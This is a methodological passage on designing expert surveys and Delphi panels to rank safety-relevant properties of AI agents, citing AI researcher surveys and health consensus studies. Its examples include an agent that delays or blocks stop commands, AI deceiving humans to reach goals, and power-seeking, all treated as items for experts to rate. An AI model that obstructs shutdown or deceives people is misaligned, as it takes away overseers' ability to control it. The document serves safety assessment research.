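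Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research. Scepticism might also be the cause, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. Respondents also read a short passage, most versions of which warned about advanced technology, and their views barely changed. One passage is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that information alone would change their minds. The comparison between groups includes at most ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

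### Reweighting the answers

Suppose 60 safety researchers and 40 other people rate "obstructs halting". If 80% of the safety researchers (48 people) and 40% of the others (16 people) call the property critical, the raw result is 64%.

If safety researchers make up only 20% of the field, the organisers can reweight the answers so that each group counts in proportion to its real size:

(0.20 × 80%) + (0.80 × 40%) = 16% + 32% = 48%

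If the study keeps only the properties that at least 60% of respondents call critical, it will keep this one based on the raw figure but drop it based on the reweighted figure, even though the answers are the same.

Reweighting also makes the result less precise. Each safety researcher counts as a third of a person and each of the others as two people. By the usual approximation, the reweighted figure is about as precise as one from 60 equally weighted people.

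Reweighting is appropriate when a survey is meant to measure what a field believes. A regulator who wants to state that "most AI researchers consider this property critical" needs a figure in which each group counts in proportion to its share of the field. Reweighting also requires information about the people who didn't answer. For *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the researchers knew the field, publication record, career length and previous AI work of everyone they had contacted. They used this information to estimate how likely each type of person was to reply, and gave more weight to answers from the types that seldom replied.

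If the question is whether a property makes harm more likely, reweighting can discard expertise. Safety researchers may have spent years studying how agents respond to shutdown commands. Cutting their weight from 60% to 20% because other researchers outnumber them does not show that the others are right. But some people became safety researchers because they were already worried, so their 80% partly reflects who enters the field. No choice of weights can separate that effect from what they have learned. The result also depends on where the organisers draw the boundary of the field. If it includes everyone in machine learning and safety researchers are only 5% of it, the figure falls to 42%.

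Publishing the 80% and the 40% separately and applying the rule to each group is more informative. The protocol in *A core outcome set for localised prostate cancer effectiveness trials* does this with patients and health professionals. An outcome goes on the list if both groups agree to include it and comes off if both agree to exclude it, and the rest are discussed at a meeting. Under that rule, "obstructs halting" would go to the meeting, where the safety researchers could explain what the others might have overlooked.

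### Specialists, company staff and affected people

Critics of specialist panels argue that people overrate the subject they work on. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* offers some support. Researchers forecast whether repeating experiments would give the same result, and they were more optimistic about work in their own speciality. Their forecasts about that work were also slightly less accurate, though the difference could have been due to chance. Saeri and colleagues, whose experts rated only risks they knew about, acknowledge that these experts may be especially concerned about those risks.

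Generalists may not understand what they are rating. Field's results make this a serious worry for a property such as "has a model of itself", but less of one for "an authorised person can stop the system partway through a task", which any software engineer can follow. But each specialist knows only part of the list, so is poorly placed to compare all the properties on it. One solution is for specialists to write a short explanation of how each property could lead to harm, which the whole panel reads before rating the properties.

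Employees of AI companies have a more obvious conflict of interest. If "carry-over between jobs" goes on the list, their employers may have to pay for tests or delay a product. But they have worked with systems that outsiders have never seen, and a panel without them could overlook a property that appears only in daily use.

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, tested whether company staff answer differently from other experts. They asked 92 experts whether leading AI companies should adopt each of 50 safety practices, and 51 replied. On a scale from −2 to 2, company staff were the most supportive, averaging 1.54, compared with 1.36 for people from civil society and 1.16 for academics. This is the opposite of what one would expect from their conflict of interest. However, the organisers had chosen people for their knowledge of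 safety and governance, and these may be the employees least likely to put the product first. It is also easy for an employee to endorse a practice that the company already follows.

The result is a reason to include company staff, but not to assume they are impartial. In their statement on competing interests, Saeri and colleagues argue that anonymous, aggregated answers limit the influence of individual interests. Aggregation dilutes one person's vote but would not correct a bias that many panellists share. Publishing company staff's answers as a separate group would let readers check for such a bias.

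People affected by AI systems, such as customers or workers whose applications a system screens, seldom know how the systems work. Advocates of including them point out that they know about harms specialists may miss. *Using the Delphi Technique to Determine Which Outcomes to Measure* makes this case for patients, whose concerns clinicians and researchers don't always recognise. Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) found evidence of a similar gap in AI. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* reports their survey of 743 members of the US public and 175 AI practitioners about 12 values. The public put more emphasis on safety, privacy and performance, while practitioners chose fairness more often and rated the values as less important overall.

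That survey was about which values matter, a question everyone has standing to answer. But being affected by an agent doesn't help anyone judge whether a self-model makes the agent more likely to evade its rules, which is a question of cause and effect. Affected people can contribute more by judging how bad different harms would be and by suggesting candidate properties in an open first round. For example, a customer might report that an agent never shows which of its purchases can be cancelled.

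If affected people rate the list, the panel needs enough of them to influence the result. In *Development of a Core Outcome Set*, a study of bowel obstruction, 143 health practitioners and 10 patients or carers answered the first round. The ten would barely have affected a simple average. Including affected people may also influence how other panellists rate. In *Core outcome set development*, Macefield, Blencowe and colleagues (2013) randomly chose which health professionals would see patients' ratings between rounds. Those who saw them then rated 21 items as important, while those who saw only other professionals' ratings rated 16 as important, although the differences on individual items were small.

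### How many answers each item needs

Manyara, Purvis and colleagues (2024), in *Sample size in multistakeholder Delphi surveys*, repeatedly drew smaller panels at random from three large health surveys and counted how often an item's median score matched the full panel's. The medians matched for 68% of items with 20 people, 76% with 40, and 81% with 60. One of the three surveys needed 80 people to reach 80%. Doubling the panel from 80 to 160 added about three percentage points. For a single group, such as clinicians, panels of 20 to 30 people matched between 64% and 77% of that group's medians.

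For a list of properties, 60 to 80 answers per item is therefore a reasonable target, with at least 20 to 30 from any group the organisers want to report separately. These figures are based on how stable median scores are, which doesn't show whether the scores are correct. Percentages vary more than medians. If 60 randomly chosen people split about evenly on whether a property is critical, the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points either way.

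The target applies to each item rather than to the whole panel, because people may skip what they don't know. Organisers also have to allow for dropouts. The asthma protocol calls for about 180 people at the start so that 80 remain at the end, assuming 30% leave in each round. At Field's response rate, recruiting 180 people would take 1,800 invitations. At the 55% that Schuett and colleagues achieved with hand-picked experts, it would take about 325, which may be more experts than the organisers can name.

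### What to publish about the panel

It is often unclear by what criteria researchers have selected their experts, according to SIBE's *how experts become what they are*, an article from a German business school. To let readers judge a panel, the organisers should publish:

- their definition of an expert, and how many respondents met each entry criterion;
- the numbers invited, answering and finishing for each recruitment route, with a note where they don't know;
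- the make-up of the invited group beside that of the respondents;
- the number of answers to each item in each round;
- each group's results before any reweighting, together with the weights;
- respondents' employers, by type, and any financial interests.

Some details about respondents can identify them. If only six respondents work in industry, a table that also gives their country and seniority may reveal who they are, and they may answer less frankly if they expect to be identified. Schuett and colleagues listed the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, but withheld the demographic data and written comments. Organisers can also merge very small groups before publishing, and tell respondents at the start what they will release.

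## Wording the questions and choosing the scale

An expert who gives "obstructs halting" 5 out of 5 for importance might mean that it makes harm more likely, that it makes harm worse, or that most future agents will have it. The expert might also mean that assessors can measure it, or that developers can do something about it. One expert could reasonably answer these five questions very differently for two properties:

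| Question | Carry-over between jobs | Obstructs halting |
|---|---|---|
| How much does it raise the chance of harm? | Somewhat: the agent may follow an out-of-date instruction | Little, because it matters only when someone needs to stop the agent |
| How much worse does it make the harm? | Slightly | Much: the agent keeps spending until morning |
| How likely are future agents to have it? | Almost certain, because customers want it | Uncertain |
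| Can an assessor measure it? | Easily: plant a fact in one job and look for it in the next | With difficulty, over many runs |
| Can the developer change it? | Yes, by deleting the stored notes | Perhaps, by retraining the model |

Carry-over ranks above obstruction for how common it will be, but below it for how bad the harm would be. If the organisers ask only about "importance", each respondent has to pick one of the five meanings or mix several, and nobody can tell afterwards which meanings an answer reflects.

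Asking how much concern a scenario deserves can leave it unclear whether people are judging how disastrous it would be, how likely it is, or both. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey of AI researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, had this problem. In it, 1,345 people rated how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. The spread of false information came first, with 86% choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern, followed by dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, at 73%. The organisers acknowledge that their data can't show which of these judgments the ratings reflect.

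AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also shows that people can call a problem important without giving it priority. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may give people what they ask for instead of what they want. While 54% considered this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, only 31% thought it more valuable to work on now than other problems in AI.

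The organisers should choose questions according to how they will use the answers. An assessor with two weeks to examine one agent needs to know how likely and how severe the harm is, and what can be measured in that time. A regulator planning for the next five years also needs to know how common each property will become. Likelihood and severity need separate questions, and Saeri and colleagues gave their 272 experts a scale for severity alone.

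### Answer formats

The same question can take several answer formats. For a list of 20 properties, they compare as follows:

| Format | What it costs each respondent | Statistics it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Five-point rating | 20 quick ratings | Median; share of answers at or above a chosen point |
| Nine-point rating | 20 ratings with finer distinctions | The same, usually with fewer ties |
| Choosing a top three | Reading the whole list and making three choices | Number of people who chose each property |
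| Full ranking | Putting 20 items in order, which is hardest in the middle | Median rank; share of people who put one property above another |
| Paired comparison | 190 choices to cover every pair | Share preferring each property; estimated scores; number of contradictory choices |
| Best–worst choice | About 15 sets of four, with two choices in each | Times chosen best minus times chosen worst; estimated scores |
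| Spreading 100 points | Adding up to 100, which is manageable for five outcomes but tedious for 20 properties | Average share; ratios between shares |

Ratings are easy to give, but a respondent can give every property a 4, and scores can bunch together as they did in SHERPA's second round. Ratings are also ordinal, meaning that they show only order, so the step from 4 to 5 may represent a much larger difference in harm than the step from 1 to 2. An average treats all steps as equal, while medians and percentages don't depend on their size. A nine-point scale helps only if respondents can distinguish between adjacent scores, such as 6 and 7.

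The other formats force respondents to choose between properties. With *n* properties there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so ten properties make 45 pairs and 20 make 190. Organisers can divide the pairs among respondents and estimate a score for each property. In a common model, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that someone picks A over B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores. If 75% pick A, A's score is three times B's. This ratio doesn't measure how much more harm A causes, because 100% would pick A if everyone thought it even very slightly more dangerous.

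Best–worst choice gets more information from fewer questions. An expert who sees four properties and names the most and least dangerous has ranked five of the six pairs, leaving only the order of the middle two unknown. Fifteen sets of four are enough to show each of the 20 properties three times.

All these comparisons are relative, so one property will come first even if every property on the list is trivial. Researchers also need a rating, or a question about the size of the harm, to learn whether the top property matters.

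Spreading points works best when the options are outcomes of which exactly one will happen. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The 2,704 answers came out like this:

| Outcome | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
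| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 5% |

The means add up to 100%, but the medians add up to only 75%, because the middle answer for each outcome can come from a different person. Using the medians as the group's forecast therefore leaves a quarter of the probability unassigned. Dividing 100% among the options is a poor fit for properties because one agent can have several of them.

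Asking for probabilities leads to mistakes even among people who work with numbers. On questions about when AI would reach various milestones, 206 participants in the same survey gave lower probabilities for later dates. That is impossible, since anything achieved within ten years is also achieved within twenty. The organisers removed 555 such answers, about 3% of the total.

### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

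AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran the survey in October 2023 with academic collaborators, and the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the results in October 2025. The organisers tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at any of five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. They had 18,459 working email addresses and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

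The researchers took several steps to avoid attracting only people with strong views. The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. After a pilot in which a $50 reward substantially raised the response rate, they offered it to everyone. They also looked up public information on 369 people who responded and 589 who didn't. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Most demographic factors had no statistically significant association with answers about when advanced AI would arrive or how it would turn out. But women expected less extreme outcomes, and people who took their first degree in Asia expected advanced AI about 11 years sooner.

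To keep the survey short, the organisers showed most questions to only a random subset of respondents. This makes the number of answers to a single question look low, which has confused some critics.

*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (*Scientific American*, 2024) suggested that the survey was biased towards alarm. Katja Grace, who led the survey, later published a general reply to critics, AI Impacts' *FAQ*. It addresses the charge that unconcerned people skipped the questions on extinction or dropped out. According to the *FAQ*, 95% of those who answered anything reached the end, and respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Even if the missing people had all been the least worried, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe would still have been 5%.

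The reply accepts that AI safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, but argues that there were too few to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, and the median was still 5% among those who had given it little or no thought. In response to the suspicion that the organisers wanted to please their funders, Grace says that money for such work was easy to find and that much of it went to respondents, to reduce bias. Readers can check the work themselves rather than rely on that argument, because the team registered its analysis in advance and released the questions and anonymised data.

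The reply deals well with skipped questions and dropouts. It is less conclusive about the 85% who never answered, because their employers and citation counts don't reveal their opinions. The check on people who had thought little about the subject helps, but it concerns catastrophe rather than the survey's questions about traits of AI systems.

### Traits of AI systems in 2043

Those questions are the part of the survey closest to a list of safety-relevant properties. Between 649 and 667 people said how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The published JAIR text gives the overall pattern, and Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) gave percentages for three of the traits in an earlier version of the paper. Results for six of the eleven were:

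| Trait | Result |
|---|---|
| Find unexpected ways to achieve goals | 82.3% said likely or very likely |
| Be able to talk like a human expert on most topics | 81.4% said likely or very likely |
| Frequently behave in ways that surprise humans | 69.1% said likely or very likely |
| Sometimes deceive humans to achieve a goal, without humans intending this | Median of at least "even chance" |
| Be trustworthy in explaining their own actions | Median of "even chance" |
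| Take actions to attain power | Median below "even chance", the lowest of the eleven |

The other five traits had medians of "even chance" or higher. Opinion was divided on every trait, and no more than 55% of respondents chose "very likely" or "very unlikely" for any one of them.

These answers show how likely people thought the traits were, not how important they thought the traits would be. Seeking power was rated least likely, yet Grace and colleagues describe it as arguably the most sinister of the eleven, because it is central to a prominent argument that AI could cause human extinction. An assessor who read the results as a ranking by importance would test whether an agent can talk like an expert before testing whether it tries to gain power. The results can help assessors decide which properties to prepare tests for because they will probably be common.

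The phrase "at least some" also affects what the answers mean, since a single system would be enough to make the statement true. On a related question, about whether users of *typical* advanced systems in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for a system's choices, 61% of 912 people chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The median answer for trustworthy explanations in 2043 was "even chance". Respondents may have expected 15 years of progress, or they may have thought that a few systems would give trustworthy explanations while most would not. The organisers changed both the date and the kind of system, so the answers can't show which.

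In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi argues that the probabilities for the traits contradict each other, but doesn't name a contradictory pair. Two probabilities would contradict each other if respondents had rated a trait as more likely than another trait that it implies. Thezvi also finds it hard to imagine that no system will deceive people unintentionally by 2043. This is persuasive, since one such system would be enough to make the statement true.

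### How wording changed the answers

The organisers randomly gave each respondent one of two forms of the questions about when AI would reach a milestone. Some respondents saw fixed probabilities and said in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the milestone. Others saw fixed dates and gave the probability of reaching it within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Most people considered "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The first group's combined answers gave a 50% chance of reaching it within 17 years, and the second group's gave a 50% chance within 34 years. Because the assignment was random, the wording probably caused the difference. The organisers said they didn't know which form was more accurate, and gave the two equal weight.

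Across both forms of the question, respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. Other respondents considered the "full automation of labor", when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and gave it a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two milestones should arrive at about the same time, but the answers are 69 years apart.

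Grace and colleagues can't fully explain the gap between the 2047 forecast for tasks and the 2116 forecast for occupations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations followed others on truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, which may have reminded people of obstacles. Some respondents may also have considered when employers would adopt the machines, although the instructions ruled this out. thezvi takes 2047 as the researchers' real view and thinks 2116 means little except for comparison with similar surveys. That is a reasonable guess, but thinking about particular jobs could just as well have made people more careful.

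These effects are less damaging to a ranking than to a forecast. If a form of question doubles every answer, the order of the items stays the same, so organisers who want a ranking should use one form for the whole list. Effects from the wording of individual items are harder to remove. In the same survey, a group of 1,321 people gave a mean estimate of 16.2% for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group, of 661 people, gave a mean of 19.4% for the chance that this would happen *because people couldn't control advanced AI*. The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely, and chance alone would rarely produce this gap between groups of these sizes.

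Mentioning a specific cause may have made the danger easier to picture. On a list of properties, an item that describes how harm would happen could therefore score higher than one with only a label. The organisers should define every item at the same level of detail, and explain how harm would happen either for all of them or for none.

The share of people who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51% between those two questions, but the median doubled from 5% to 10%. As thezvi points out, hardly anyone gives an answer such as 7%, so a small shift can move the median from one round number to the next. Publishing the full distribution prevents readers from mistaking such a shift for a large one.

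Examples can have a far larger effect. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Those who first saw the odds of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X" gave estimates almost a million times lower. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but organisers who include examples should give everyone the same ones and publish them with the results.

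### Multiplying scores

A study with separate scores for separate questions often needs a single ranking at the end. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey: AI Reliability & Security Research Priorities*, surveyed 53 specialists about 105 research areas. The specialists rated areas of research, not properties of AI systems. They scored each area from 1 to 5 for importance and for tractability, meaning how readily further work would lead to progress. The organisers then calculated:

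promise = importance × tractability

The top area averaged 5.0 for importance and 4.25 for tractability, giving 5.0 × 4.25 = 21.25 out of 25. An average of 5.0 means everyone who rated the area gave it the highest score, which is more likely when few people rate it.

Keeping the two questions apart was a good decision, because readers can see whether an area scored well for its importance or its tractability. Multiplying the scores requires stronger assumptions. It treats the steps on each scale as equal, and it treats a score of 4 as twice as much as a score of 2. Ordinal ratings guarantee neither. Suppose two areas have these average scores:

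| | Importance | Tractability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area A, scale from 1 to 5 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| Area B, scale from 1 to 5 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 9.61 |
| Area A, same answers numbered 0 to 4 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Area B, same answers numbered 0 to 4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.41 |

A ranks above B with the first numbering and below it with the second, although the experts' answers are the same. A ranking that depends on whether the lowest answer counts as 0 or 1 isn't reliable for areas this close together. It is safer to plot the two scores against each other and look first at areas that are high on both. If the organisers want to multiply the scores, they can check whether the ranking stays the same when the numbering changes.

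Multiplying quantities is sound when each is measured on a scale with a true zero and equal intervals, as probabilities and sums of money are. If an agent has a 10% chance of losing $40,000 in a year, the expected loss is $4,000, and a 20% chance would double it. This is a good reason to ask experts for such quantities when they can estimate them.

### One question, badly and well worded

A first draft of a question about "obstructs halting" might read:

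> How important is it that advanced AI does not resist shutdown or escape human control? (1 = not important, 5 = very important)

"Important" has all the meanings described above. "Advanced AI" could be a chatbot or a system that runs a power station. Resisting shutdown and escaping control are different behaviours, so someone who rates them differently has no correct answer to give. The wording also invites agreement, since few people would say that escaping human control doesn't matter. A better version describes a situation and changes one thing in it:

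> A company's AI agent writes software and makes purchases overnight without supervision. An authorised person can send it a stop command at any time. Version A obeys every stop command within a minute. Version B delays or blocks one in twenty, but is otherwise identical. (1) If 1,000 such companies used version A for a year and another 1,000 used version B, in how many of each group would the agent cause at least one loss of $100,000 or more, to anyone? (2) How large would such a loss typically be with each version? (3) What is the main reason for any difference between your answers for A and B? You may answer "I can't judge" to any part.

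The first part measures the effect on the chance of harm, and the second measures the effect on its severity. The organisers should calculate the difference between A and B for each respondent before taking the median. Someone who answers 10 and 14 and someone who answers 100 and 104 disagree about how dangerous agents are in general, but agree that obstruction adds four losses per 1,000 companies.

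A survey needs separate questions on whether future agents will obstruct attempts to halt them and whether assessors can measure such obstruction. People who run tests for a living may be the best ones to ask about measurement.

The better version takes much more effort, since with 20 properties each respondent would have to give 80 numbers and 20 reasons. The organisers could use best–worst choice to reduce the list to about five properties and ask the long question only about those. The answers also apply only to the agent described. A property that matters little for an overnight purchasing agent may matter more for an agent that manages hospital records, so a second scenario may be needed.

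In the pilot, test respondents can think aloud as they answer, as they did for AI Impacts. The organisers can also split the panel randomly in half and give each half a different wording. With a panel of 60, 30 people per half is enough to detect a difference as large as 17 versus 34 years if answers don't vary too widely, but not enough to detect a small difference.

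## Running Delphi rounds and deciding when experts agree

In a Delphi study, the organisers put the finished questions to the same experts at least twice. Suppose 20 experts rate "carry-over between jobs" from 1 to 5 for how much it raises the chance of serious harm. The study then has five steps:

1. Each expert gives a rating and a reason, without seeing anyone else's.
2. The organisers count the ratings, summarise the reasons and remove the names. Their summary might show that 15 experts chose 4 or 5 because old instructions can mislead the agent, and that one chose 2 because the company can delete the agent's notes in seconds.
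3. The experts read the summary beside their own earlier ratings and rate the property again. One who hadn't thought of deleting the notes may go from 4 to 3. Another may stay at 4 and write that companies rarely delete anything.
4. The organisers apply a stopping rule to decide whether to hold another round.
5. They report the ratings from every round, the main reasons and any remaining disagreement.

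Delphi studies differ in how they decide when to stop. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, reviewed 287 studies that aimed for agreement. About 30% stopped after a preset number of rounds, 23% when the panel agreed and 9% when the answers stopped changing, while 46% gave no clear rule. Most held two or three rounds.

A fixed number of rounds lets experts plan their time, but the study may end while opinions are still changing. Stopping as soon as the panel agrees biases the result towards agreement, because only a panel that disagrees gets another chance to change its mind.

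### What anonymity and feedback are for

Dalkey explained that anonymity weakens the influence of whoever talks most. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) point out in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups* that it also limits the influence of dogmatic members, whom groups sometimes follow instead of the most knowledgeable ones. In a Delphi study, a junior engineer can contradict a famous professor without either knowing who wrote what. The organisers usually do know, because they have to send reminders and match each person's answers between rounds.

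Feedback addresses the problem that each expert knows only part of what the panel knows. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows and leave out what only one member knows. If an engineer has watched an AI agent act on a note that was months out of date, a professor on the panel can learn about it from the written feedback.

The organisers control the feedback, and *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* warns that the way they summarise results can steer the panel. For example, quoting four comments about misleading notes and none about deleting them would make the low rating look like a mistake. Readers often can't check for this. In the review by Schifano and Niederberger, 93% of the studies fed back a summary of the group's answers, but 62% did not report how they had analysed the written comments.

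### Argument and conformity

If ratings move closer together between rounds, the experts may have persuaded one another, or some may have given in to the majority. Bolger and Wright, in *Improving the Delphi process*, reviewed research in social psychology and concluded that anonymity removes neither normative pressure, which is the wish to fit in, nor informational pressure, which comes from treating the majority view as evidence.

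An expert who finds that 17 of 19 colleagues disagree has some reason to reconsider. But the 17 may all have read the same influential paper, or some of them may have followed the majority in an earlier round. In either case, their view has less independent support than 17 separate judgments would provide.

Schifano and Niederberger describe several experiments on how feedback affects participants' answers. In one, by Barrios and colleagues, participants were more likely to move towards the group when the feedback showed more than 75% agreement than when it showed less. When agreement fell short of the required level, some appeared to move away from the majority on purpose. The researchers suspected they were trying to influence the result, which is a reason not to show the required level beside the feedback. In a randomised experiment by Meijering and Tobi, experts who saw their own previous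 answers changed them less often, although this did not affect the final level of agreement.

Bolger and colleagues tested whether opinions change for the better, using forecasts they could check. Participants changed their forecasts least often in medium-sized groups. Group size had no effect on how much the changes improved accuracy.

Agreement can also grow between rounds even when most panellists barely change their ratings. *Strategies to enhance risk communication about medicines in Malaysia* reports a Delphi study in which the spread of ratings shrank for 21 of 23 items between two rounds, although the median change across the items was zero for 31 of the 39 panellists.

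Convergence is weak evidence that a panel has learned anything, given these results and the early RAND experiment, in which people who simply answered twice converged about as much as people who saw feedback. Arguments may still have an effect, since few studies have recorded why people changed their answers. Organisers can find out by asking everyone who changes a rating which comment, if any, persuaded them. If ten people lower their rating of carry-over and eight of them mention the point about deleting notes, argument is the more likely explanation.

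*Delphi Critique*, a classic attack on the method, calls its results "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". It also objects to vague questions and snap judgments, and reports that in most cases the opinions of experts and laypeople were indistinguishable. Careful wording can make questions less vague, and requiring experts to give reasons can reduce snap judgments. The comparison with laypeople is harder to answer for AI properties, because nobody can yet check whose ratings are right. The critique also complains that hardly anyone was studying the method itself, and this has become worse. Schifano and Niederberger cite figures showing one methodological study for every Delphi study in 1975, and one for every 19 in 2016.

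### Consensus rules

A consensus rule turns a set of ratings into a yes or no. Suppose the 20 experts have rated three properties as follows:

| Property | Ratings | Mean | Median | Within one point of the median | Exactly on the median | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 fives, 6 fours, 1 two | 4.55 | 5 | 95% | 65% | 95% |
| B | 6 fives, 9 fours, 4 threes, 1 two | 4.0 | 4 | 95% | 45% | 75% |
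| C | 10 fives, 10 ones | 3.0 | 3 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

A and B pass if the organisers require at least 90% of ratings to be within one point of the median. Only A passes if they also require more than 60% of ratings to be exactly on the median. A and B pass if they instead require at least 70% of ratings to be 4 or 5.

C fails all three rules. Half the panel thinks it matters greatly and half thinks it hardly matters, so its mean is a moderate 3 even though no expert rated it 3. Reporting only the means would hide the strongest disagreement on the list.

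The rules also measure different things. If all 20 experts rated a property 1, it would pass both rules based on the median, because everyone agrees. It would fail the "4 or 5" rule, which tests whether the panel agrees that the property is important. Organisers who use that rule need another one to distinguish agreement that a property is unimportant from a split panel.

The organisers have to fix the consensus rule before they see any ratings. Otherwise, they could choose a rule that gives the result they want. Organisers who expected B to matter could keep it by choosing "at least 70% rate it 4 or 5", while those who wanted a shorter list could drop it by requiring more than 60% of ratings to fall on the median. Either rule would look reasonable in print. Only 36% of the studies that Schifano and Niederberger reviewed reported defining consensus in advance. Another 3% defined it afterwards,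 and the rest did not make the timing clear.

The cut-off matters too. The review found that 70%, 75% and 80% were the most common, and B would pass at 70% and 75% but fail at 80%. A percentage is also hard to interpret without knowing the scale. The review describes a comparison by Lange and colleagues of scales with 3, 5 and 9 points, all with a 75% cut-off. The nine-point scale produced the most agreement and the five-point scale the least, but the scales also differed in how many points counted towards agreement.

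For a property like C, the written reasons are more useful than any percentage. In *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, Speed and Metwally (2025) use the category "conditional consensus" for items on which ratings differ but the reasons fit together. The two halves of the panel may have had different agents in mind, as in the earlier example of "can modify its own code". If so, the organisers could put a narrower statement to the panel, such as that C matters for agents that can spend money. The panel should confirm it, because whoever decides that the reasons fit together has a lot of influence. In Speed and Metwally's study, one facilitator made that decision.

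### A 70% rule in use

*Health technology assessment framework for artificial intelligence-based technologies* (Di Bidino, Daugbjerg and colleagues, 2024) applied a 70% rule to AI in medicine. Health systems use health technology assessment to evaluate a treatment or device before adopting it. Experts rated whether each of 65 topics belonged in such an assessment of AI. Most of the topics were not system properties, though a few, such as the accuracy of the AI model, came close.

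The researchers took 45 topics from a European framework and added 20 from the literature. They invited 87 experts, and 46 answered both rounds. The experts rated each topic on a scale from 1 to 9, divided into three bands: 1 to 3 meant "not important", 4 to 6 "important but not critical", and 7 to 9 "critical". A topic reached agreement if at least 70% of the ratings fell in the same band, so the panel could also agree that a topic was unimportant. In the second round, the experts answered the same questions after seeing what percentage had chosen each score.

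The panel judged 48 topics critical, including 14 of the 20 new ones. Model accuracy ranked first, with 97.8% of ratings in the top band, and bias in the data was also in the top ten, with 91.3%. Changing the cut-off would hardly affect these results.

Three of the topics that passed would have failed if one more expert had given a lower score. Regulatory status passed with 71.74%, which corresponds to 33 of 46 experts. Two economic topics, the characterisation of uncertainty and heterogeneity, passed with 70.45% (31 of 44) and 71.11% (32 of 45). An assessor who uses such a list should treat these topics as borderline, even though the published result lists them simply as "critical".

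Di Bidino and colleagues also warn against reading too much into the topics that failed to reach consensus. The experts did not agree on including environmental topics, possibly because few people have experience assessing them. Some terms, such as "explainability", had no shared definition. Similarly, "self-model" might fail to reach consensus in a list of AI properties because half the panel was unsure what it meant.

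### Agreement and stability

Agreement is how close the experts' answers are in one round, and stability is how little those answers change from one round to the next. A panel can have either without the other. If property C gets ten ratings of five and ten of one in three successive rounds, the disagreement is stable, and another round would probably add nothing. If 90% of the panel rates a property highly in one round but only 60% does in the next, the panel agreed in the first of those rounds, but its answers weren't stable.

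Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues (2024) developed *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)*, a checklist of what researchers should report about studies that seek consensus. They accepted an item only if at least 80% of panellists supported it in two rounds. An item on reporting how patients and the public had taken part received 87.5% support in the first round, 73.1% in the second and 76.0% in the third, so it failed. Comments showed that some panellists thought it depended on the subject of the study, and that others disliked the terminology.

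*Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) describes a different procedure, used for DELPHISTAR, a checklist specifically for Delphi studies. The researchers accepted an item as soon as 75% of the panel rated it 6 or 7 out of 7, then removed it from later rounds. This shortened the questionnaire, but nobody could see whether support would last. Several items passed in the first round with 75% or 76%. An item with the same votes as the one on patients would have passed immediately under this procedure, and nobody would have seen it lose support later.

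The organisers could keep the questionnaire short by asking again only about AI properties near the cut-off. They should also compare each person's answers between rounds, because a percentage can stay the same even when experts change their minds. B would stay at 75% if three of the 20 experts moved from 4 to 3 and three others moved from 3 to 4.

The group that runs a study may also overrule the panel. ACCORD's steering committee voted 11 to 0 to restore the item on patients, because patient involvement is essential in some kinds of study. The committee published the votes and its reasons, so readers can judge the decision. A restored property should carry a similar note, since an assessor would otherwise assume the panel had endorsed it.

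### Dropout

Some experts leave between rounds. Among panels that did not grow, Schifano and Niederberger found that the last round had on average 19% fewer people than the first. Dropout makes the results less precise, and it can also make experts appear to agree when they don't. Suppose three of the five experts who rated B below 4 get tired of being in the minority and stop answering. Support rises from 15 out of 20 (75%) to 15 out of 17 (88%), so B passes an 80% rule even though nobody has changed a rating.

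The organisers can detect this by recalculating the first-round results using only the people who finished. If B's first-round support among those 17 people was already 88%, the apparent rise came from dropout. The organisers can also keep inviting people who miss a round. In an experiment by Boel and colleagues that the review describes, the response rate was 61% when the organisers invited everyone to every round, and 46% when they invited only those who had answered the previous round.

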